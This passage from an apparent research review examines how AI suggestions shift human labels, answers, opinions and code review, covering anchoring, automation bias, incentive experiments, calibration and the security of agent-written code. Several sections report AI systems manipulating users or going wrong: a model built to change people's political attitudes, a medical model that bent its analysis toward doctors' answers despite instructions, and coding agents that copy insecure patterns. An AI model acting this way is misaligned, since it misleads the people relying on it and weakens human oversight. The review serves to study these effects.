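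The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The results cover the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

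Neither the first three figures nor the bonus had a meaningful effect on performance. People who had to enter a correct value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Although the paper's abstract emphasizes the missed errors, accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for personal characteristics. Some people may have accepted figures to avoid the extra work, while others may have looked for the right value and found that the suggested one was correct.

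A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes toward AI and automation. People with less favorable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics.

The skeptics' advantage may depend on how often the suggestions are wrong. When four of seven suggested figures are wrong, a person who rejects both right and wrong figures 10 percentage points more often gains about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. If only one in ten were wrong, that person would lose 8 points. The skeptics may also have been better at telling right figures from wrong ones, but skeptical annotators won't necessarily produce better labels when the model is fairly accurate.

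People caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules shown on the screen. Only 21% of people accepted a correct figure that required some knowledge of emissions accounting. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so people might have made many of these mistakes anyway.

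### When is a move toward the model a correction?

A person who changes their label to match the model's may be giving up a good judgment or fixing a bad one. Agreement with the model rises equally in both cases, so researchers need a third opinion to tell which happened.

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), NIST assessors judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. They agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time on 22 topics they judged from scratch, and 72% of the time on 14 other topics where they saw GPT-4o's answer first. Some of the 16-point difference could be due to the different topics.

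The researchers then asked another person to judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. On topics without suggestions, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. If suggestions changed 16 of every 100 judgments to GPT-4o's answer, and those 16 were typical disagreements, about 8 would move to the independent judge's answer and about 5 away from it. Agreement with GPT-4o would rise by 16 points, but label accuracy, measured against the independent judge, would rise by only about 3.

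When the assessors had seen GPT-4o's answer and still disagreed with it, the independent judge sided with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with them 37% of the time. The assessors had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. These findings rest on one person's judgment, however. Thakur and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 as a judge, and it agreed with GPT-4o much more than the independent person did, but a second model is a poor substitute for a human check if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

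In the parser experiment, a shift toward the parser's answer was more often an error than an improvement. The fifth student ranked the competing labels for each sentence without knowing their source. When the labels disagreed about which word another word depended on, this student preferred the human-based answer to Turbo's corrected output 64% of the time and to RBG's 61% of the time. The human-based answer was preferred about 78% of the time where a student had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but only 58% of the time where both parsers gave it.

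Starting from a parser's output doesn't seem to make labels less accurate when the parser is better. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four annotators labeled Czech sentences, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a parser that was right about 91% of the time. On the strictest measure, their labels were 94.5% accurate when they corrected the parser and 94.3% when they worked from scratch, a difference well within the margin of error. Correcting was also faster and produced more consistent labels. Berzak's parsers matched the human labels only 82% of the time, which may be why the two studies reached different conclusions, although they also used different languages and types of text.

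A model can also improve labels after people have finished. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* compares ways of recording details of brain scans from published papers. The model's entries were 95.6% accurate, those of graduate students 94.2%, and those from a human process with several rounds of review 99.6%. The researchers found the last human errors by checking where the human and model entries differed. This method cannot find an error that both made, so all three figures may be a little too high.

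### What if there is no right answer?

On subjective tasks, a changed label may be neither an error nor a correction. In the New York conversations, unaided annotators found four quotes in which a speaker mentioned basing a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of three personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19, enough to tie for second place. A health department could draw different conclusions about its residents from the two sets of labels. GPT-4 may have detected mentions that people had overlooked, or it may have applied the category more broadly. To find out, the researchers would have to decide what the category means and then reread the quotes.

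Suggestions can also hide real disagreement. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same people label online comments about the housing market twice, first without help and then by correcting a language model's labels. The annotators marked how concerned each writer was and what the writer blamed. In the second round, they agreed much more, and the mix of labels changed significantly. Francis and colleagues call this an erosion of subjectivity. Practice may have contributed, since the unaided round came first. But if people differ about how worried a comment sounds, higher agreement can mean that the labels contain less information.

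### What can an unaided sample add?

A project that uses suggestions can still have people label some randomly chosen items without them. This shows how far the suggestions shift the labels, and gives developers labels for testing the model fairly.

In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists extracted details from 893 pathology reports while seeing a model's draft, and also labeled 196 of those reports without it. The draft hardly changed how well they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.015 higher with the draft, and the median change was zero. Chow and colleagues conclude that the draft did not systematically shift the pathologists' labels toward the model's answers.

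The result is some evidence for this, because two people who follow the same draft should agree more. But if the pathologists already agreed on almost everything, there was little room for an increase. Scoring the model against both sets of labels for the 196 reports would be a more direct test. If it scored no higher against the labels made with its draft, its reported accuracy of 92% would be more convincing. Even then, the finding might not apply to subjective labels, since most of the details were stated in the reports.

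To avoid anchoring, *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labeling what a text reveals about its speaker, collected each person's own label before showing them the model's. The model picked up some clues that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. An expert reviewed a set of items chosen mainly because the human and model labels differed.

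If people review only the labels that differ from the model's, their agreement with the model can only rise or stay the same, so the original labels remain the fairer test of the model. To judge whether the changes improved the labels, a reviewer should compare the two versions without knowing which came from the model, as the fifth student did in the parser experiment. It also helps to review some items on which the person and the model agreed, since both may have been wrong.

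A fairly small unaided sample can reveal a large shift. With 200 items and true agreement of 60%, the estimate will usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true value, which is close enough to detect the 20-point inflation in the example above. A sample of this size is much less informative about rare labels. A label that applies to 2% of items would appear only about four times, so measuring it well requires a larger sample or one that deliberately includes more items likely to have the label.

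## Which cognitive mechanisms do the results support?

Most experiments so far show that suggestions change what people produce, but few show why. Annotators who move toward a model's labels may be anchoring on them, saving effort, or deferring to a source they consider better than themselves. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary something that should affect each mechanism differently.

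The table lists five such changes and what each should do to the suggestion effect, compared with an ordinary session in which a person sees the suggestion first and has no special reason to doubt it or be careful.

| Mechanism | Person answers before seeing the suggestion | Person learns the source is unreliable | Person earns money for accuracy | Person has more time | Person sees the suggestion but doesn't use it |
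|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Smaller | Little change | Little change | Slightly smaller | Effect remains |
| Automation bias | Smaller | Smaller, if overtrust is the cause | Smaller | Smaller | Only errors of omission remain |
| Fixation | Smaller for ideas already found | Little change | Little change | Little change | Effect remains |
| Self-persuasion | Smaller | Little change, if the text stays the same | No clear prediction | Little change | No effect, unless the person's own text leans the same way |
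| Informational influence | Little change | Smaller | Smaller for weak arguments | Smaller for weak arguments | Effect remains |
| Effort saving | Smaller | Smaller, if checking becomes worthwhile | Smaller | Smaller | No effect |
| Reasonable reliance | Little change | Smaller | Smaller only where checking pays | Smaller only where checking pays | No effect |

Two of the "little change" entries are based on experiments that predate language models. Tversky and Kahneman's participants shifted their estimates toward a number even though it came from a wheel of fortune, so a warning about the source should do little to reduce anchoring. Jansson and Smith's design students copied features despite being told not to, which suggests that a warning would also do little to reduce fixation.

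The rows for automation bias and effort saving are nearly identical because one proposed cause of automation bias is that people save attention. To tell the two mechanisms apart, researchers would have to see what people looked at before accepting a suggestion.

### When is it reasonable to miss an error?

Suppose a person would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, and her assistant gets 90 right. If she always defers to the assistant, her detection rate is zero because she accepts all ten of its errors, but she still gets 30 more questions right than she would have alone.

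Disagreeing with the assistant gives her little reason to overrule it. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 42 questions, of which the assistant gets 36 right and she gets 6 right. If she overrules it on a random third of these, she corrects 2 errors but rejects 12 correct answers, which leaves her with 80 correct answers.

Even when a user has a specific reason to doubt an answer, overruling the assistant may not improve her results. Suppose the assistant answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and something looks odd to her about five of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones. If she overruled it on all 14, she would end up with 86 right answers instead of 90. On such questions, overruling helps only if more than half of the answers that look odd are wrong.

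She could also check the answers. If a check takes five minutes and always finds the right answer, checking everything takes 50 minutes for each error found. Checking only the 42 disagreements takes 35 minutes per error, but it misses the four questions on which both are wrong. Either approach is worth the time only if an error would do enough harm.

A missed error is evidence of bias only if the person's reliance doesn't adjust to how reliable the assistant is or how much time and effort checking takes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides this failure into two parts. One is relying on the assistant too much or too little overall. The other, discrimination loss, comes from not recognizing the cases in which the assistant is wrong and the person would be right.

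By this standard, some alarming results look different. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read ChatGPT's explanations missed most of its errors, but they would have been right slightly more often if they had accepted all its verdicts (78% of the time instead of 74%).

The same is true of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment with a simulated aid. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the aid's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Based on the radiologists' reported accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, the least experienced would have rated about 62% of those 40 mammograms correctly, and the most experienced about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given them 70%, so the most experienced radiologists' additional skepticism improved their accuracy very little on average.

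Even a perfectly rational person can make worse decisions with an assistant. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which someone must decide whether to treat a patient who may be in one of three states. Without advice, further tests are worth paying for. With advice, whatever it is, they are no longer worth their cost, so the person stops testing. The decisions become about 18% less valuable, but the savings on tests more than make up for it. Advice cannot reduce the value of the decisions in this way when there are only two possible states. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the person was wrong to rely on the assistant.

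### What happens when accuracy pays?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested reliance with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. For each of seven puzzles, a hidden instruction made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

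People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a machine's answer with little scrutiny. They accept that deferring to a better source can be sensible.

In this experiment, deferring didn't lower people's scores on average. The chatbot was set to be wrong about half of the time, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, roughly five percentage points more than people without it. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Designers can sensibly aim for this, but a person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't achieve it by choosing when to defer.

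Confidence is a better sign that something went wrong. It averaged 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among those without, a difference more than twice the gain in accuracy. It also did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. But these people received no feedback, so they had little basis for correcting their impression.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, gave some participants a reason to be careful by offering them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point.

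| Result | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot's right answers, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot's wrong answers, when consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

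People with incentives and feedback rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. They evidently examined the answers more closely, since greater suspicion of the chatbot alone would have made them reject more of both. So people without incentives and feedback could have caught more errors than they did. This supports effort saving, and automation bias in the sense of following a machine instead of checking for oneself.

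People who were paid for accuracy and got feedback solved more of every kind of puzzle, including those done without the chatbot. But there was no sign that wrong answers from the chatbot became less harmful. Compared with working alone, wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 12 points without incentives and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. The difference between these two effects is uncertain (95% interval roughly −3 to 17 points).

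Reasonable reliance explains these figures less well. People with incentives and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles without the chatbot and 63.3% with it, so consulting it brought no gain on average, even though they could see their own errors. If they consulted it mainly on puzzles they couldn't solve, even a source that is right half of the time should have raised their overall accuracy. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small gain, and seven puzzles give people little time to learn how reliable a source is.

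### Money without feedback

Because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, their experiment can't show what payment does by itself. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied payment alone. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle. They chose details that a language model would probably invent, and the model they used was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

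In three of the experiments, some people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. The table gives the results of the last two. People could ask for the model's answer in Study 3, and it appeared automatically in Study 4.

| Condition | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
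| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 3, the paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost about half a cent. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. The design does rule out that deferring benefited people, but deferring could still have been a reasonable bet given what they knew beforehand. A person who can answer only about a quarter of the questions, and who knows chatbots as a generally good source of facts, may sensibly expect the chatbot to do better. Under the payment rule, she should answer whenever she thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong.

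The effect of payment is harder to explain by a belief that the chatbot is the best available source. People who believe that should consult it at least as often when they are paid for accuracy. In Study 3, paid participants consulted it less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In Study 4, everyone saw the advice automatically, and payment still doubled the share of correct answers. Unpaid participants therefore probably relied on the chatbot partly for convenience. Paid participants may also have looked for answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

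Payment closed only part of the gap between people with and without AI. The stakes were small, so larger incentives might close more of it. Still, the remaining gap suggests that a displayed answer affects people for reasons other than saving effort. Most people with AI apparently believed the answers they gave. In Study 2, their average confidence was 76 out of 100 without payment and 74 with it, compared with 30 and 38 for people without AI.

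### Does more time help?

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people solved the puzzles, some with only 30 seconds for each. On the puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the limit. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about equally often, 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it.

If people accepted wrong answers mainly because checking took too long, the time limit should have made them accept more. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell instead, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because someone who ran out of time could not follow any answer. The share of right answers people followed also fell, from 80% to 67%, which suggests that unfinished puzzles lowered both figures.

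Time seems to matter less in co-writing, since the assistant in the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues also influenced the posts of people who did not hurry. The wish to save effort can't easily explain this on its own, although some unhurried writers still treated suggestions as the easiest path. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues called the suggestions "more like a default".

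### Do people know how reliable the assistant is?

To rely on an assistant reasonably, people need to know how often, and preferably when, it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) tested whether people know this by comparing the confidence that models assigned to their own answers with the confidence people had in those answers after reading the models' explanations.

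Their measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a person is 90% confident about 80 answers, of which 70% are right, and 50% confident about another 20, of which 50% are right. The error is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

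People's calibration error was much higher than the models' own on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence figures therefore contained information about reliability that their ordinary explanations did not convey. Someone who follows a wrong answer under these conditions may be reasoning well from a false belief about the model's accuracy. That fits the overtrust account of automation bias, but paying people to be careful would not give them the missing information.

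Supplying it does seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Everyone had the flawed advice, unlike in the earlier trial with 44 doctors, and the researchers varied what else the doctors saw. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and traffic-light color for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

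The paper presents the traffic-light cues as a way to reduce automation bias, but they also gave doctors new evidence about which recommendations were wrong. Even an unbiased doctor would have used that evidence. The result is therefore equally compatible with doctors relying on the recommendations reasonably and with the cues interrupting a bias. Randomly colored lights could help separate these explanations, since they would draw attention to some recommendations without indicating their quality.

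Warnings that apply to a whole conversation give people less information to act on. In the second experiment of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 1,216 people talked with a model that tried to change their political attitudes. A general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points (p = 0.053), and a more specific one reduced it by 3.5 points (p = 0.046). Across both experiments, however, warnings lowered people's overall trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

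People can evidently discount a message without changing their general opinion of its source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. The reduction fits informational influence, since people should give less weight to arguments from a source they have reason to doubt. Anchoring or fixation alone should produce little change. The null result for warnings in co-writing is too imprecise to contradict this.

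### Does it help to answer first?

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

People who started alone produced 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for those who had the model from the start (p = 0.063). Their ideas were also less similar to the model's, with a similarity score of 0.65 compared with 0.90 (p = 0.006). The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.19). Qin and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that early use of the model leads to fixation.

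The similarity result has simpler explanations. The people who started alone had at least three ideas on their list before they saw the model's, and those ideas would lower their average even if they copied everything afterwards. The scoring method may add to the difference. As the paper describes it, the score is the length of the vector of an idea's similarities to all the model's suggestions. With k equally similar suggestions, that length is √k times the similarity to each one. If two people's ideas were equally close to each suggestion they saw, a person who saw eight suggestions would score about 1.4 times as high as a person who saw four, which is about the factor by which the two groups' scores differ.

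The number of ideas is more direct evidence about fixation, but it is harder to interpret because participants had to give at least three. One participant who had the model from the start said it was "difficult to think of something more creative than AI". Fixation could explain this, but so could a fair judgment that the model's ideas were good.

For judgments with better and worse answers, the fullest test with a language model comes from medicine. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through up to six cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and revised their answers after seeing it.

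Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's answer first and 82% when they answered first, a difference of 3 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). Before seeing the model's answer, doctors averaged 75%, and the model alone scored about 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

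Anchoring could explain that advantage, because people who see an answer first should stay closer to it, and staying close to this model's answers generally raised scores. Reasonable reliance predicts a similar benefit from following the model, but it gives less reason to expect the order to matter. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so the trial can't show whether doctors who answered first would have caught more errors.

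The order also changed the model's advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them and 3% of the time when it had not, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Someone who answers first and then shows the answer to the model may therefore get a less independent second opinion. An experiment on anchoring has to keep the person's answer from the model, or the two groups will see different suggestions.

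Work on older decision aids fills part of this gap. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found a higher risk of anchoring when they saw the AI's findings from the start than when they first made their own assessment. The system classified images and did not generate text.

Buçinca and colleagues tested a broader set of interruptions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), also with a decision aid that was not a language model. Their "cognitive forcing functions" make people think before they accept a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

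These interruptions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the recommendations did, and they most helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. This fits effort saving and automation bias, because people evidently had some unused ability to reject bad advice. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

### Where do programmers look?

Outcomes alone can't show whether people overlooked the evidence against a suggestion or saw it and followed the suggestion anyway, but eye tracking can help.

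*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Labels attributed some passages to an AI tool, although people had written all of the code. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

Participants looked at labeled code for longer, by up to 15 seconds (about 60%) on a 25-line passage. But their eyes jumped the same distance between the points they looked at. Shorter jumps indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants did not read the labeled code more thoroughly, although many had said in interviews that they reviewed it more carefully.

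This is evidence against the idea that people stop paying attention to something once they know a machine wrote it. But besides naming the source, the label highlighted the passage and added a header containing the supposed prompt. Both changes could attract attention regardless of who wrote the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some to learn the code's purpose and others to check whether the code matched the prompt.

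The researchers planted faults but did not measure how many of them the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra looking improved detection. The participants were also reviewing a colleague's file with an eye tracker in front of them, and a programmer who has just requested a function and wants to finish may behave differently. Khojah and colleagues report that in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang and colleagues, 2024), programmers who knew that code came from GitHub Copilot searched more and looked back and forth more often between code and comments. Knowing the source does not seem to have made people look less in either study.

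When people use a model to answer factual questions, researchers can record whether they open a source. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logs whether participants follow the model's links or search the internet before answering. Researchers could use such records to check whether people who accepted a wrong answer had seen evidence against it.

Written reasons are weaker evidence of how carefully people considered a suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), people explained why they accepted or rejected a model's suggestions for improving a text. Ten of the 22 explanations for accepting a suggested data source endorsed it without giving a specific reason, while most explanations for rejecting one identified a particular fault. Some people may have accepted suggestions without examining them, but agreeing usually takes less explanation than objecting, even for someone who has thought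 hard.

### Learning from the model or persuading oneself?

Informational influence and self-persuasion could both explain the results of the co-writing experiments. A conversation experiment separates the two better because the participants and the AI argued for different positions.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared people who argued with an AI partner to people who wrote an essay without one. Those who defended their own political views to the AI ended up with less polarized opinions than the essay writers (d = 0.43). Self-persuasion should have the opposite effect, because stating a view should strengthen it. The paper attributes part of the change to the AI's arguments for the other side.

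People who argued against their own views changed their opinions less than the researchers had expected. This further weakens the case for self-persuasion, but only in conversation. A debating partner presents arguments as somebody else's, while a writing assistant offers them as the writer's next sentence, and self-persuasion should depend on that difference. The result therefore shows that a model's arguments can change opinions, but not that writing has no effect.

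### A verdict for each mechanism

The table shows how well the results support each mechanism in each setting. "Supported" means an experiment varied something relevant and the result favored the mechanism over at least one rival. "Compatible" means the mechanism could explain the results, but so could others.

| Mechanism | Writing code | Forming opinions | Generating ideas | Answering and reviewing | Labeling |
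|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Untested | Untested | Untested | Compatible | Compatible |
| Automation bias | Compatible | Does not apply | Does not apply | Supported | Compatible |
| Fixation | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Untested | Untested |
| Self-persuasion | Does not apply | Compatible in co-writing, contradicted as the main cause in debate | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
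| Informational influence | Compatible | Supported in debate, compatible in co-writing | Compatible | Supported | Compatible |
| Effort saving | Compatible | Contradicted as the only cause | Compatible | Supported | Compatible |
| Reasonable reliance | Compatible | Does not apply | Does not apply | Compatible, but doubtful when people get feedback | Compatible |

To judge whether people show automation bias when answering questions, this report uses the test proposed by Jovchevski and colleagues, which requires that a person could have consulted evidence against the wrong suggestion. Shaw and Nave's puzzles meet this requirement because participants could work out the answers, and many did when they had no chatbot. The film questions mostly don't. A person's overall strategy can still be reasonable when the requirement is met, because someone can gain on average from following a generally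 helpful assistant and still miss an error that a minute's thought would have revealed.

The evidence for informational influence in reviewing comes from experiments in which model-written criticisms helped reviewers report more real flaws. Thinking harder or trusting the model more would not by itself have shown them where to look.

Suggestions shifted people's labels substantially, but the evidence about why is limited. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, suggestions did not save annotators time, which makes time saving a less likely explanation. In the emissions task, the bonus made no meaningful difference, but people rejected fewer figures when they had to supply corrections, as we would expect if they were saving effort. No labeling experiment varied the model accuracy reported to participants, which would be the most direct test of whether their reliance was reasonable.

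Many papers name a mechanism that their design can't distinguish from others. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, for example, anchoring, saving effort and sensibly believing that ChatGPT is usually right would each have lowered the scores of doctors who received flawed advice.

The term "overreliance" has the same problem. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without a model's suggestion, and their texts were more similar to the suggestion when they had seen it. Of the four similarity measures, only matching sentiment (p = 0.004) remains significant after correction for multiple tests. A writer who learned something from the suggestion would also have written a more similar text, so similarity can't show that anyone relied on the model too much.

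## Do the laboratory results carry over to current assistants and real work?

In most of the experiments, the assistant offered a line, a paragraph or an answer while a person was writing or deciding something. Even in the 2026 studies by Jost, Mousavi and their colleagues, programmers worked with an assistant on one small program. Many programmers now give the whole job to an agent, a model that can edit files and run programs. They describe a change, the agent writes and tests it, and a person reviews the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company where the share of code changes labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026.

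This brings uptake u close to 1 in the accounting formula given earlier. The term for mistakes people would have made themselves becomes negligible, and the final flaw rate is roughly q(1−d), the share of suggestions that are flawed multiplied by the share of flaws that reviewers miss.

### How often do current models write insecure code?

The most important figure for a reviewer is the share of code that works but is insecure, because ordinary tests usually catch code that doesn't work. Recent estimates of this share range from under 1% to over 60%.

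*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. The researchers removed the code around 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six agents to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. The agents had to replace a function, a whole file or a large part of the program, which averaged about 4,100 lines. Between 74% and 91% of their solutions worked, but at most 25% both worked and resisted the researchers' attacks.

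One agent had to rebuild a feature that imports YAML files. It wrote 207 lines of code, compiled them, and ran 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's standard reading method, which lets an uploaded file create objects of the attacker's choosing. Two other agents used the library's safe mode.

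In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues gave 32 models 119 short functions to complete. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's figure had fallen from about 30% for GPT-4o to about 10% for GPT-5, but did not improve further with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), the agent Claude Code did much better on a different set of tasks, 48 in total.

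| Test | Model | Works but insecure | The same, when asked for secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 41% |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% | Not tested |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | Not tested |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 7.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with very different results, so differences between the tasks probably explain most of the range. Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities that were hard to fix, and a project's own developers had let each one through, so people had failed every task at least once. The 64% figure therefore cannot be generalized to everyday code, and it does not show that agents are less careful than programmers.

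Asking for secure code helped in both tests that tried it. In the Claude Code test, the number of programs that worked but were insecure, which a user might accept by mistake, fell from about 18 in 240 to about 2. The share that were both working and secure rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. The paper concludes that the request trades functionality for security, but a program that fails is easy to notice.

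*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents copied insecure patterns from neighboring code, and wrote safer code when the neighboring code was safe. When asked to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. That rate is higher than people achieved in most of the experiments on reviewing, but it covers only code known to be flawed, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

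### Do engineers leave security for later?

*From Preventive to Reactive* argues that assistants lead engineers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. The study interviewed 15 engineers, 14 of whom then completed a realistic task with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The instructions did not mention security, and neither did any of the engineers' first prompts (one passage in the paper reports that 12 of the 14 omitted it).

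Only two of the 14 engineers found a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a way to overload the server. With so few participants, the true share of engineers who would find such problems could be from about 2% to 43%.

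The interviews had just covered security, which should have made participants more careful than usual. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant who was satisfied with it said he would not have been satisfied with it at his actual job.

The study had no group working without an assistant, so the claim that attention has moved rests on what the engineers said about their own habits. Programmers in the 2017 research on password storage, who had no AI, also tended to ignore security until somebody asked for it. Engineers who leave security out of their prompts may be continuing that habit. The omission arguably matters more now, because a person who writes code by hand has further chances to think of security along the way.

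### What happened when a company doubled its output?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling the number of code changes merged per engineer within a year. The researchers analyzed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use increased output by about 46%.

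The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

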